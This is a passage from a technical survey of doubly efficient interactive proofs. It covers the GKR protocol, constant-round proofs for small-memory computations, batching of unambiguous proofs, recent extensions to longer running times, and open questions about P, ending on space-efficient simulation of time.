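| Verifier's time | $n$ times a polynomial in $D$ and $\log S$ |
| Verifier's memory | proportional to $\log S$ |
| Communication | $D$ times a power of $\log S$ |
| Rounds | on the order of $D \log S$ |

The protocol uses public coins. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2.

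The published bounds on the verifier's time differ. The 2008 conference paper by Goldwasser and colleagues gives $(n+D)$ times a power of $\log S$, which is tighter than the product in the table. Goldreich obtains the tighter bound for circuits of polynomial size, using a variant that labels gates with bits. The difference matters for circuits of moderate depth, such as when $D$ is about $n$, because $n+D$ is still linear in the input length while $n$ times a polynomial in $D$ is at least quadratic.

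Consider a circuit with 100 layers of $2^{20}$ gates each, or about 105 million gates. For each layer, the prover sends 141 field elements: three coefficients for each of 40 sum-check polynomials and 21 coefficients for one line polynomial. The whole circuit requires 14,100 elements, or a little over 100 kilobytes if each takes 61 bits. The error bound is below one in $10^{14}$.

The prover can run in polynomial time because it proves statements about one layer at a time, whereas earlier protocols turned the entire computation into a single algebraic expression. Polynomial time can still be slow, and *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) estimates that a naive implementation of the prover takes $S^3$ steps or more. A later section covers the much faster provers that followed.

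### How the verifier evaluates the wiring polynomials

In step 2 the verifier needs one value each of $\mathrm{add}_i$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i$, but it doesn't have time to compute them from a list of the layer's gates. Goldwasser and colleagues first give a "bare-bones" protocol, in which both parties can query an oracle for the wiring polynomials, and then replace the oracle. In the bare-bones protocol, the verifier makes only $2D$ queries, at random points that depend on its coins and not on the prover's answers.

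Regular wiring makes this easy. Suppose gate $a$ in one layer always takes its values from the two gates whose labels are $a$ followed by 0 and $a$ followed by 1. For labels $a$ of $k$ bits, the wiring polynomial is

$$(1-b_{k+1})\,c_{k+1} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \bigl[a_jb_jc_j + (1-a_j)(1-b_j)(1-c_j)\bigr].$$

The example's $\mathrm{mult}_2$ is the case $k=1$. For a layer of a million gates, the verifier multiplies about 22 short factors without reading a list of gates.

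Computations that use only logarithmic memory have circuits with similarly regular wiring. A machine with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations, where a configuration records the memory contents and the machine's position in its input. The circuit starts with a table of which configurations lead to which others in one step, then computes which are reachable in two steps, then four, and so on. To test whether $u$ leads to $v$ in twice as many steps, it checks whether $u$ leads to $w$ and $w$ leads to $v$ for some configuration $w$. The gates for this test have labels of the form $(u,v,w)$ and take the entries for $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ as inputs, so checking the wiring only requires comparing parts of labels. Arithmetization turns that comparison into a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate in time polynomial in $\log n$.

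Circuits that are only log-space uniform can have more complicated wiring, but a program with logarithmic memory can generate it, and one with similarly little memory can evaluate the wiring polynomials at any point. The verifier therefore asks the prover for each value and has the prover prove it using the protocol for logarithmic-memory computations. The parties repeat this inner protocol until the chance that the verifier accepts any false wiring value is at most 1/100. Adding the main protocol's error of 1/100 gives a total error of at most 1/50.

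Goldreich avoids the inner protocol by using a universal circuit that first constructs the log-space uniform circuit and then evaluates it on the input. The universal circuit has regular wiring whatever circuit it constructs, so the verifier can evaluate its wiring polynomials without the prover's help. The universal circuit construction increases the depth by a factor on the order of $\log n$.

If the wiring has no short description, the verifier has to read the whole circuit, but it can do this before the input arrives. In this preprocessing phase, it draws all its coins, computes the $2D$ wiring values needed for those coins, and stores both. The phase takes time polynomial in $S$, but the size of the stored data is only polynomial in $D$ and $\log S$, and the later interaction with the prover is as fast as before.

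The verifier can use the stored data for only one conversation, because the prover learns the coins as the conversation proceeds and could use them to cheat in the next one, even on a different input. According to Thaler, one early implementation spread the preprocessing work over a batch of inputs to the same circuit. He also gives a protocol for computations that apply one small circuit to many separate pieces of data. In that protocol, the verifier's preprocessing takes about as long as reading one copy of the small circuit.

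### When depth approaches running time

The verifier does some work for every layer, even one with few gates. It saves time only if the layers are wide enough that evaluating one directly would take much longer than checking the few dozen short messages that replace the evaluation.

Matrix multiplication suits the GKR protocol because its circuit is shallow. The schoolbook method for two $1024 \times 1024$ matrices needs $2^{30}$ multiplications, which can all go in one layer, followed by ten layers of additions. The circuit has depth 11 and about two billion gates, and the protocol checks it in 563 rounds. Freivalds' check is simpler for a single product, but the GKR protocol also handles longer computations that are still shallow and have no special check.

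The GKR protocol works poorly for a computation that applies a scrambling function a billion times, each time to the previous result. Unless there is a shortcut, the circuit has at least a billion layers. In general, a program of $T$ steps in which every step depends on the one before gives a circuit of depth about $T$, unless someone finds a way to parallelize it. The verifier then takes time at least $T$, so it saves no time over running the program itself.

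Goldreich puts the limit for a doubly efficient proof at a depth nearly linear in the input length. A circuit with $n^3$ gates and depth $n$ falls within this limit, and the verifier still saves a factor of nearly $n^2$ over evaluating the circuit. The theorem does not cover polynomial-time problems whose only known circuits are deeper.

Even for deep circuits, the verifier needs little memory, because between layers it remembers only which layer it has reached, the current point and the claimed value there. Every polynomial-time problem has log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size, so every such problem has a public-coin interactive proof in which the verifier uses logarithmic memory and polynomial time. Theorists already knew that only polynomial-time problems have such proofs, so the 2008 result settled exactly which problems these verifiers can check. Earlier, Fortnow and Lund had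 built such proofs only for problems with shallow circuits, and their honest prover needed more than polynomial time.

### Other consequences

The theorem gives its best bounds for NC, the class of problems with circuits of polynomial size and depth at most a power of $\log n$. When these circuits are log-space uniform, the prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier's time is $n$ times a power of $\log n$, and the communication is a power of $\log n$. This covers every problem that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in $\log n$.

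The protocol also shortens zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover holds a secret solution of $k$ bits that a circuit of depth $D$ can check. The prover runs the GKR protocol but replaces each of its messages with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the message and prevents the prover from changing it later. It then proves in zero knowledge that the verifier would have accepted the hidden messages. This proof is short because the GKR verifier does little computation. The total communication is $k$ times a polynomial in $D$ and the length of the cryptographic keys, while most earlier zero-knowledge proofs needed communication that grew with the time needed to check the solution. The construction assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Goldwasser and colleagues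 also derive one-round arguments, which a later section covers.

Finally, the theorem gives proofs for computations with limited memory, using the configuration circuits described above. If a program runs for $t$ steps with $s$ bits of memory, the verifier's time is $n$ times a polynomial in $s$, however large $t$ is. The honest prover's time is polynomial in $t \cdot 2^s$, because the circuit has gates for every triple of the at least $2^s$ configurations. For a program that runs in polynomial time, this is polynomial in $n$ when $s$ is proportional to $\log n$, but not when $s$ is $(\log_2 n)^2$. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the prover's time could be polynomial in $t$ alone without making the verifier slower.

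## Proofs for computations that use little memory

The GKR prover's running time grows exponentially with the program's memory. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020, revised from a 2016 paper) avoids this by working only with configurations that the program passes through. Its honest prover runs in polynomial time for any polynomial-time program, and its verifier runs in nearly linear time if the program's memory is small enough. The protocol has a constant number of rounds, while the number in the GKR protocol grows with the circuit's depth.

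This approach suits some programs with very deep circuits, such as the billion-step scrambling computation from the previous section. If the scrambled state is only a few hundred bits long, a short message can hold the program's entire memory at any moment.

### The 2016 theorem

Suppose that an algorithm decides a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time with $S$ bits of working memory, which does not include the space that holds the input. For any constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the problem has a public-coin interactive proof with these costs:

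| Resource | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in $n$ |
| Verifier's time | $n$ times a power of $\log n$, plus $n^\delta$ times a polynomial in $S$ |
| Communication | $n^\delta$ times a polynomial in $S$ |
| Rounds | a constant that depends on $\delta$ |

The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2. The verifier needs nearly linear time mainly to encode its input. If it can look up values of the input's low-degree extension, its running time no longer includes the term in $n$ and can be shorter than the time needed to read the input.

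The paper limits memory to $n^\sigma$ for an unspecified small constant $\sigma$. Goldreich's *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* (2017) gives the limit as $n^{0.499}$. He had learned from the three authors that the polynomial in $S$ is almost quadratic. With $S = n^{0.499}$, the square of $S$ is $n^{0.998}$, which leaves a factor of $n^{0.002}$ before the second term in the verifier's time reaches $n$. For an input of a million bits, $n^{0.499}$ is about 986 bits. The next section covers polynomial-time programs that need much more memory, which fall outside the nearly linear bound.

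Some dependence on memory is unavoidable. If a problem has an interactive proof in which the communication and the verifier's memory are at most $B$ bits, an algorithm can decide it with memory polynomial in $B$ by exploring the possible conversations, so a problem that needs a lot of memory cannot have a very short proof of this kind. The factor $n^\delta$ also seems necessary. Reingold and colleagues point out that, under reasonable complexity conjectures, the communication in a constant-round proof for these computations cannot grow more slowly than every power of $n$.

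The theorem also covers randomized programs, to which the GKR protocol does not directly apply. With a pseudorandom generator that Noam Nisan published in 1992, a program that uses $S$ bits of memory and runs for $T$ steps needs only about $S \log T$ random bits. The verifier chooses these bits and sends them to the prover, which makes the program's run deterministic.

### Cutting a long run into pieces

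The protocol checks claims that a program, started in configuration $u$ on input $x$, reaches configuration $v$ after $T$ steps. To prove such a claim, the prover sends $k-1$ intermediate configurations at equal intervals. This leaves $k$ claims about runs of $T/k$ steps, and the original claim is true if all of them are. For a run of a billion steps and $k = 1{,}000$, the prover sends 999 configurations, and each of the 1,000 new claims covers a million steps.

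Suppose the parties already have a protocol for million-step runs. Checking a billion-step run by cutting it into a thousand pieces and using the protocol on each would take the verifier a thousand times as much work, so the verifier would gain nothing by cutting up the run.

If the verifier instead checked only ten of the thousand pieces, chosen at random, a cheating prover would usually escape detection. The prover could run the program honestly for 499 pieces, replace the memory contents with ones that lead to the answer it wants, and run the program honestly from there. Only the piece containing the replacement would be false, so the verifier would miss it 99% of the time. To catch it half the time, the verifier would have to check 500 pieces.

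Random checks would work if many pieces were false. If 100 of a thousand pieces were false, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The protocol therefore has to force a prover with one false piece to make false statements about many others.

Batch verification is the task of checking $k$ claims together with less work than checking each one separately. Shamir's theorem shows that this is possible in principle, because a machine can check $k$ claims one after another in the same memory, with only about $\log k$ additional bits to keep count. Goldreich estimates that the verifier's time in the general PSPACE protocol grows with the fourth power of the memory, so checking a million claims that need 1,000 bits each takes only about 8% longer than checking one. However, the prover in that protocol is far too slow for delegation.

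Reingold and colleagues found a batch verification method that keeps the prover efficient, and they apply it repeatedly. They start with runs so short that the verifier can check them directly. Each level then makes the runs $k$ times longer but increases the communication by a factor of only about $k^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ can be any positive constant. Reaching runs of $T$ steps takes $\log_k T$ levels, so the communication grows by a total factor of about $T^\alpha$ instead of $T$.

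A smaller $\alpha$ reduces communication but requires more rounds, because each level multiplies the number of rounds by a factor proportional to $1/\alpha$. Suppose the program runs for $n^3$ steps, with $k = n^{0.3}$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Then there are ten levels, and batching multiplies the communication by $n^{0.3}$. Even without the hidden constants, the number of rounds is $10^{10}$. With $k = n^{0.15}$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, batching multiplies the communication by only $n^{0.15}$, but there are twenty levels and $20^{20}$ rounds, or about $10^{26}$. Goldreich gives the general bound as exponential in roughly $1/\delta$. "Constant-round" here means that the number of rounds does not grow with the input, but the constant may be far too large for any real network.

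### How checksums multiply a prover's lies

The batching method is easiest to explain for claims that have exactly one valid written proof. Suppose each proof is written as a probabilistically checkable proof, which a verifier can check by reading a few random positions, even if the proof is long. This check is safe only if the prover fixes the proof before the verifier chooses the positions. An interactive prover that sees the positions first could invent answers that pass the check.

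Sending all $k$ proofs would prevent the prover from changing them later, but would take too much communication. Instead, the prover writes the proofs as the rows of a matrix and sends the parity of each column, which is 1 if the column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The verifier picks a few columns and asks the prover to reveal them. It checks that they match the parities and that the revealed positions of every row pass the usual test.

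For example, suppose that only the third of three claims is false, and that the valid proofs of the first two are 1011 and 0110. If the prover sends the parities 1100 and answers honestly about the first two rows, the third row must be 0001. The prover then has to answer for that row as if it had sent 0001 in advance, and a fixed proof of a false claim almost always fails the test.

Simple parities do not stop a prover that lies about two rows. Suppose two rows contain the same false claim. The prover sends the parities of only the other rows, waits for the verifier to choose columns, and then gives the same invented answers for both false rows. These answers cancel in the parity, so the verifier accepts.

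A longer checksum for each column protects against lies in up to $d$ rows. It uses an error-correcting code to ensure that any two different columns with the same checksum differ in more than $2d$ places, so at most one column that matches the checksum differs from the correct column in at most $d$ places. With the Reed-Solomon code, which is based on polynomials, $2d$ field elements per column are enough.

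The prover can now respond in two ways:

- If it departs from the valid proofs in at most $d$ rows, the checksums tie it to one fixed matrix. The row for a false claim then almost certainly fails the test.
- If it departs from them in more than $d$ rows, the verifier can find one of those rows by random sampling. The verifier asks for the full proofs of some multiple of $k/d$ rows, chosen after the prover has revealed the columns.

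With 10,000 claims and $d = 100$, a sample of 500 rows misses every altered row less than 1% of the time. Most of the altered rows may belong to true claims, but the prover still cannot explain them, because each true claim has only one valid proof and the prover's earlier answers contradict it. The argument does not extend to all of NP, where a true claim can have several valid proofs and the prover might be able to produce another one that matches its answers.

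Longer checksums allow smaller samples. If $d$ is about $\sqrt{k}$, the checksums and the sampled proofs together take about as much communication as $\sqrt{k}$ full proofs, apart from logarithmic factors. To reduce this further, the parties can batch the sampled proofs again instead of sending them in full. Each claim in the new batch also requires the proof to match the answers already given. Repeating this step reduces the growth in communication to $k^\alpha$ for any constant $\alpha > 0$.

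### Unambiguous interactive proofs

Above the lowest level of the construction, the claims being batched have interactive proofs instead of written ones. An unambiguous interactive proof is the interactive counterpart of a unique written proof. In Goldreich's definition, at each of the prover's turns, at most one message lets it go on to convince the verifier with probability at least 1/2, whether the claim is true or false. Sum-check and the GKR protocol have this property. Zero-knowledge proofs do not, because their honest prover hides its secret by choosing at random among many acceptable messages.

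To batch $k$ unambiguous proofs, the parties run them in parallel. In each round, the prover writes its $k$ messages as the rows of a matrix and sends only a checksum of each column. The verifier replies with one set of random coins for all $k$ proofs. The prover must send the checksums before it sees the coins, because otherwise it could choose its messages to suit them. After the last round, the verifier opens a few columns from every round and checks whether the original verifier would have accepted each of the $k$ conversations.

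The verifier also samples some of the conversations to check whether the prover departed from the prescribed messages in many of them. A full transcript of each sampled conversation isn't enough, because the prover now knows all the coins and could search for a different conversation that would have succeeded with the same coins.

The verifier therefore replays each sampled conversation from every round. For round $i$, it keeps the transcript through the prover's $i$-th message and continues the protocol with new random coins. If the prover first departed from the prescribed messages in round $i$, unambiguity means that it will probably fail to convince the verifier in this continuation, even if the original claim was true.

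The original verifier must be able to decide whether to accept after reading only a few positions of the prover's messages. Reingold and colleagues call such a protocol a probabilistically checkable interactive proof, and other researchers independently introduced the same idea as an "interactive oracle proof". A verifier that reads so little would usually miss a single altered bit, so the construction requires the prover to encode its messages. Two different encoded messages differ in most positions, so a few random checks can tell them apart.

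Batching also makes the verifier read $k$ times as many positions, so after a few levels it would be reading a large part of the messages. Each level therefore ends with a step that reduces the number of positions, though it also makes the messages longer. According to Goldreich, the full proof takes seventy pages.

### Interactive proofs of proximity

An interactive proof of proximity checks a claim about an input when the verifier has time to read only part of it. The verifier cannot always notice one wrong bit, so soundness is weaker than in an ordinary interactive proof. The verifier only has to reject inputs that differ from every valid input in at least $d$ positions, for some chosen $d$.

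Known protocols of this kind cover any property that a shallow circuit can check. For an input of $n$ bits, the prover and verifier exchange about $d$ bits and the verifier reads about $n/d$ positions of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million bits and $d = 1{,}000$, both numbers are about a thousand before those factors. At the end of the conversation, the verifier chooses which positions to read and a test that their values must pass.

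The 2016 theorem gives constant-round protocols of this kind for polynomial-time programs that use little memory. Their verifier uses time and communication slightly above $\sqrt{n}$ and rejects inputs that differ from every valid input in more than about $\sqrt{n}$ positions.

Later work uses proximity proofs to make batch verification more efficient. Here the "input" is a matrix held by the prover, with one row for each claim. The distance between two matrices is the number of rows in which they differ. If the correct matrix is far from every matrix that meets a certain condition, a proximity proof reduces that condition to a test on a small set of rows, and the correct rows in that set almost certainly fail the test. The verifier can then ignore the other rows.

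### Cheaper batching and longer computations

Research after 2016 also considers programs that take longer than polynomial time and may use any polynomial amount of memory. For these programs, the honest prover may take time polynomial in the running time $T$, and the verifier may take polynomial time instead of nearly linear time. The 2016 method works in this setting for $T$ up to $n^{(\log n)^\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a small constant well below 1/2.

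Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, extended the range to

$$T = n^{O\left(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}\right)}.$$

Their protocol also starts with checksums, which force a cheating prover to be wrong about many conversations. It then uses a proximity-style protocol to reduce the number of claims, and repeats the two steps until only a few are left. Batching $k$ copies of an $\ell$-round protocol multiplies the number of rounds by a power of $\log k$, and the length of each message by about $\ell$ times a power of $\log k$. In the 2016 method, the communication grew by at least a small power of $k$.

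A rough calculation gives the new limit. Suppose the prover cuts each run into $n$ pieces and uses $r$ levels, so that $T = n^r$. Each level multiplies the number of rounds by a power of $\log n$, so $r$ levels take $(\log n)^{O(r)}$ rounds. The message length is multiplied by roughly the current number of rounds at every level, so it reaches $(\log n)^{O(r^2)}$. This is polynomial in $n$ only if $r^2 \log\log n$ is at most a constant times $\log n$, so the largest possible $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}$.

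The new batching method is not constant-round, because every use of it adds a factor that grows with $\log k$.

### The four steps of the 2026 protocol

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, raised the limit to $T = n^{O(\log n)}$ with a simpler construction. They batch claims about a program's run directly, instead of first building a batching method for general interactive proofs. The program itself provides the uniqueness that batching needs, because a deterministic program has only one correct run from each starting configuration.

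Their protocol, $\mathrm{Batch}(T,k)$, checks $k$ claims at once. Each claim gives a starting and an ending configuration and states that the program gets from one to the other in $T$ steps. The prover computes a matrix with one row per claim. A row contains the starting configuration, then the configurations after every $T/\lambda$ steps, and finally the claimed ending configuration. The number of pieces, $\lambda$, is also the distance $d$ in the simplest version. The protocol has four steps:

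1. Checksums: the prover sends a checksum of every column, long enough that any two different matrices with the same checksums differ in more than $2d$ rows.
2. Shorter runs: each pair of neighboring configurations in a row makes a claim about $T/\lambda$ steps, so the matrix contains $k\lambda$ such claims. The parties run $\mathrm{Batch}(T/\lambda, k\lambda)$ on them. The verifier does not see the matrix during this run. It ends up with a test that a shallow circuit can carry out, and the matrix should pass the test if all the shorter claims are true.
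3. Proximity proof: the prover shows that its matrix is close to one that matches the checksums and passes the test. This reduces both conditions to a new test on about $k/d$ rows.
4. Fewer statements: the parties run $\mathrm{Batch}(T, k/d)$ on the claims in those rows. They also check that the correct intermediate configurations for those claims pass the new test.

For example, with 4,096 claims and $\lambda = d = 64$, the second step works on 262,144 claims about runs 64 times shorter. The fourth step returns to runs of the original length, but with only about 64 claims, times a factor that keeps the proximity proof's error small.

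The recursion stops when the runs are very short, because the GKR protocol can then check all the claims in one shallow circuit. If there are only a few claims but the runs are still long, the prover sends the whole matrix, and the parties continue with $\mathrm{Batch}(T/\lambda, k\lambda)$. The protocol begins this way when the client has only one claim to check.

### Why one false claim is enough to catch the prover

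Suppose at least one of the $k$ claims is false. Let $M$ be the matrix that an honest computation would produce from the given starting configurations, but with the claimed ending configurations in the last column. $M$ exists even if the prover never computes it. The soundness argument depends on the checksums the prover sends in the first step.

**No matrix close to $M$ matches the checksums.** The prover would have to change more than $d$ rows of $M$ to match them, so $M$ is already far from every matrix that meets the conditions in the third step. This case doesn't need the test from the second step.

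If some matrix $M'$ within $d$ rows of $M$ matches the checksums, it is the only one, because two such matrices would differ in at most $2d$ rows. The prover is therefore committed to $M'$ before it sees any coins from the second step. The verifier can check that the first and last configurations in each row of $M'$ are those in the original claims. Since one of those claims is false, at least one of the shorter claims in the corresponding row of $M'$ must be false. The second step produces a test that $M'$ almost certainly fails, and if it does, no matrix within $d$ rows of $M$ both matches the checksums and passes the test.

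In both cases, $M$ is more than $d$ rows away from every matrix that the third step would accept. The proximity proof therefore selects rows of $M$ that almost certainly fail the new test. The prover can no longer choose convenient values for those rows, because the starting configurations determine the correct intermediate configurations. In the fourth step, it must defend a false statement about far fewer rows, and the same argument applies again.

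The prover from the earlier example, which altered the memory once and was otherwise honest, falls under the second case. Its checksums identify the altered matrix, and the recursive check of shorter runs finds the false piece. A prover that sends random checksums almost always falls under the first case.

### The new limit on running time

Each call to the protocol makes two smaller calls, so the verifier's time satisfies

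$$V(T,k) = V(T/\lambda, k\lambda) + V(T,k/\lambda) + \text{a polynomial in } \lambda \text{ and } S.$$

If $T = \lambda^\rho$, each path through the recursion has to shorten the runs $\rho$ times before it reaches a base case. Between these steps, it can reduce the number of claims, but only as many times as earlier steps have increased it. The number of such paths is the Catalan number $\binom{2\rho}{\rho}/(\rho+1)$, which is less than $4^\rho$. For $T = 2^{36}$ (about 69 billion steps) and $\lambda = 64$, we get $\rho = 6$ and 132 paths.

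A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer paths but makes each call take longer. The two effects balance when $\log_2 \lambda$ and $\rho$ are both about $\sqrt{\log_2 T}$. There are then at most $2^{2\sqrt{\log_2 T}}$ paths, and each call takes time polynomial in $S$ and $2^{\sqrt{\log_2 T}}$. The verifier's total time is therefore polynomial in $S$ and $2^{\sqrt{\log_2 T}}$.

Now let $T = n^{\log_2 n}$. Then $\log_2 T = (\log_2 n)^2$, so

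$$2^{\sqrt{\log_2 T}} = 2^{\log_2 n} = n.$$

The verifier runs in polynomial time as long as $S$ is polynomial in $n$. A constant factor in the exponent of $T$ does not change this, since for $T = n^{c\log_2 n}$ the same calculation gives $n^{\sqrt{c}}$. If the exponent grows faster than $\log n$, the bound is no longer polynomial.

The new limit is mainly of theoretical interest, because no prover could run a program for $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps on an input of a million bits.

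The three results differ in the number of rounds as well as in the running times they cover:

| Result | Longest running time with a polynomial-time verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $n^{(\log n)^\delta}$ for a small constant $\delta$ | constant for polynomial-time programs |
| 2025 | $n^{O(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n})}$ | grow by a power of $\log k$ at each level |
| 2026 | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | $2^{O(\sqrt{\log T})}$, for a fixed error and apart from a power of $\log S$ |

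For polynomial-time programs that use little memory, the 2016 protocol still has the faster verifier, which runs in nearly linear time. The 2026 verifier takes time at least proportional to $S^2$. Since the 2026 protocol's configurations include the input, $S$ is at least the input length $n$, and the verifier's time is at least quadratic in $n$.

Chen and colleagues also explain why general-purpose batching would struggle to go beyond $n^{O(\log n)}$. A construction based on batching would need more than $\log n$ levels, and if each level doubled the communication, the total would exceed every polynomial. Batching $k$ proofs would therefore have to use almost exactly as much communication as a single proof, which looks hard to achieve. Their direct construction does not depend on such a method, so they consider it a more promising starting point for longer computations.

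## Does every polynomial-time computation have such a proof?

Nobody knows whether every computation that runs in polynomial time has a doubly efficient interactive proof. The known constructions need either a shallow circuit or a small memory, and many programs have neither. Theorists write P for the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, and the question about P has a strict and a weaker version:

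- Strict version: does every problem in P have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time honest prover and a nearly linear verifier?
- Weaker version: is there a single exponent $c$ such that every problem in P has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time honest prover and a verifier that runs in time $n^c$? If $c$ were 3, the verifier would have to check even a computation of $n^{100}$ steps in time $n^3$.

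If the exponent in the verifier's running time could depend on the problem, the verifier could solve each problem without a prover. Both versions of the question concern proofs, whereas arguments already cover all of P under cryptographic assumptions, as a later section explains.

### Deep computations with large memory

The GKR protocol and the small-memory protocols answer the question for parts of P:

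| Computation | Strict version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow circuit | yes, for depth up to about $n$ | yes, for depth up to about $n^c$ |
| Small memory | yes, for memory up to $n^{0.499}$ | yes, for memory just under $n^{c/2}$ |
| Deep circuit and large memory | open | open |

Neither of the first two rows covers all the computations in the other. Goldreich explains that a program with very little memory can be turned into a very shallow circuit, but the circuit may be larger than any polynomial, which would make the GKR prover too slow. Conversely, a machine can evaluate a very shallow circuit in very little memory, but doing so may take more than polynomial time.

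An obvious test case for the third row is circuit evaluation, the problem of computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input. It is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into it. Circuit evaluation has a trivial doubly efficient proof, because the verifier can evaluate the circuit without a prover. Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1977 that this takes time nearly linear in the length of the circuit's description. This doesn't settle the question for the rest of P, because translating a problem into circuit evaluation makes the input longer. A computation of $n^3$ steps on $n$ bits becomes a circuit description of more than $n^3$ bits, and reading that takes as long as running the computation. The hard cases are large circuits that a short program can generate, applied to short inputs.

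For example, suppose a program expands an input of $n$ bits into a list of $n^2$ words and then produces $n^3$ more words, each by scrambling together the previous word and the word $n^2$ places back. With $n = 1{,}000$, it performs a billion scramblings and has to keep the last million words in memory. Unless the scrambling function has a shortcut, the circuit has at least a billion layers, so the GKR verifier does at least a billion steps of work. The small-memory verifier's time grows with roughly the square of the memory, and that square is at least $10^{12}$ here. Neither protocol saves the verifier any time over running the program directly, which takes a billion scramblings.

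For the same design with $n^{k+1}$ scramblings and a list of $n^k$ words, the GKR verifier takes about $n^{k+1}$ steps and the small-memory verifier takes about $n^{2k}$. Both exponents grow with $k$, so these protocols do not settle the weaker version either.

### Limits from running both parties and from searching conversations

Goldreich shows that any problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof can be decided by a randomized algorithm in polynomial time, and by some algorithm, possibly a very slow one, using nearly linear memory.

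The time limit holds because one machine can simulate both parties and output the verifier's answer. If the verifier always accepts true claims from the honest prover, the machine errs only on false claims, and repeating the simulation makes those errors rare.

The memory limit comes from the same search through possible conversations that proves the easier half of IP = PSPACE. On the prover's turns, the machine picks the message that gives the verifier the highest chance of accepting, and it averages over the outcomes when the verifier tosses coins. The result is the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. This probability is 1 for a true claim, if the honest prover always succeeds, and at most 1/2 for a false one.

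A verifier that runs for a million steps can exchange at most a million bits with the prover, and the search needs little more memory than it takes to store one conversation. However, there can be about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ conversations, so the search is too slow to be practical. By the same argument, a verifier that runs in time $n^c$ in the weaker version implies an algorithm that uses about $n^c$ memory.

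The fast algorithm may need a lot of memory, and the algorithm with little memory may be slow. The small-memory protocols, by contrast, need a single program that is both fast and economical. Goldreich asks for a proof of, or evidence against, at least one of two conjectures about this gap:

- Every problem in P that some algorithm can decide with nearly linear memory, however slowly, has a doubly efficient interactive proof. He would find this interesting even for memory only slightly above $\log n$.
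- Every problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof has a single randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses nearly linear memory.

There is some reason to doubt the conjecture about a single algorithm. The GKR protocol covers log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and linear depth, and plausibly no polynomial-time algorithm can evaluate all of these with nearly linear memory. Goldreich therefore also suggests a weaker conjecture that applies only to constant-round proofs, which the GKR protocol does not provide.

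Known proofs do not fully cover even programs that run in polynomial time and use linear memory. A verifier whose running time grew linearly with memory, instead of quadratically, would be enough.

### What a yes or a no would prove

A positive answer to either version would show that P and PSPACE are different, which theorists widely believe but have not been able to prove. It would mean that, for some fixed $c$, memory of about $n^c$ is enough for every problem in P. The space hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, implies that some problems can be solved with memory $n^{c+1}$ but not with memory $n^c$. Those problems are in PSPACE, but they could not be in P.

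Proving that the answer is no would be a breakthrough too, because it would show that some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory, which is another long-standing open question. If every problem in P could be solved with logarithmic memory, the GKR protocol would give all of them such proofs, with verifiers that run in nearly linear time.

Most theorists expect both separations to be true, so these consequences don't indicate which answer is right. They do suggest that a complete answer without unproven assumptions will be hard to find.

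### Simulating a long computation in little memory

The answer would be no if some problem in P needed more memory than the limit allows. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that any computation of $t$ steps can be carried out with memory on the order of $\sqrt{t \log t}$, much less than theorists had thought necessary. The previous general bound, from 1975, was $t/\log t$. For $t = 10^{12}$, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

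The theorem is about multitape Turing machines, a standard model in which a program reads and writes several tapes one cell at a time. The simulation works as follows:

1. Divide the run into blocks of $b$ steps. A tape head moves at most one cell per step, so each block reads and changes only about $b$ cells.
2. For each block, identify the few earlier blocks that last wrote the cells it needs. The final block then depends on a few blocks, each of those depends on a few more, and so on, which gives a tree of height about $t/b$.
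3. Evaluate the tree with a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024.

The Cook-Mertz procedure evaluates the tree using memory of about $b + (t/b)\log b$, and choosing $b = \sqrt{t \log t}$ gives the theorem. Ordinary depth-first evaluation saves no memory, because it stores about $b$ bits at each of the $t/b$ levels, for a total of about $t$.

The procedure saves memory by computing in registers that already hold other data. Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, explain the identity behind it. Suppose two registers hold $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which must not be lost, and the machine needs the product $x_1x_2$. With arithmetic modulo a prime $p > 3$, let $m = p-1$, and let $\omega$ be a number whose powers run through all the nonzero values. Then

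$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\omega^j\tau_1 + x_1)(\omega^j\tau_2 + x_2) = x_1x_2.$$

If $p = 5$, $\omega = 2$, the registers hold 1 and 3, and the inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, then the four products modulo 5 are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Dividing by 4 modulo 5 gives 3, which equals $2 \times 4$ modulo 5. The old contents of the registers cancel out, and the machine can restore them by subtracting what it added.

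The identity extends to other polynomials, so the procedure replaces the function at each node of the tree with a low-degree extension. For every power of $\omega$, it computes the children of each node twice, once to add and once to subtract, and this repetition multiplies at every level of the tree.

In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2025) proved the corresponding result for circuits, that memory on the order of $\sqrt{s \log s}$ is enough to evaluate any circuit with $s$ gates. He groups consecutive gates into blocks. A block of $b$ gates may need values from as many as $2b$ other blocks, which would reduce the memory only to about $s^{2/3}$. He therefore adds chains of relay gates that gradually collect these values, so each block takes inputs from only two others.

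### Whether the simulation helps with delegation

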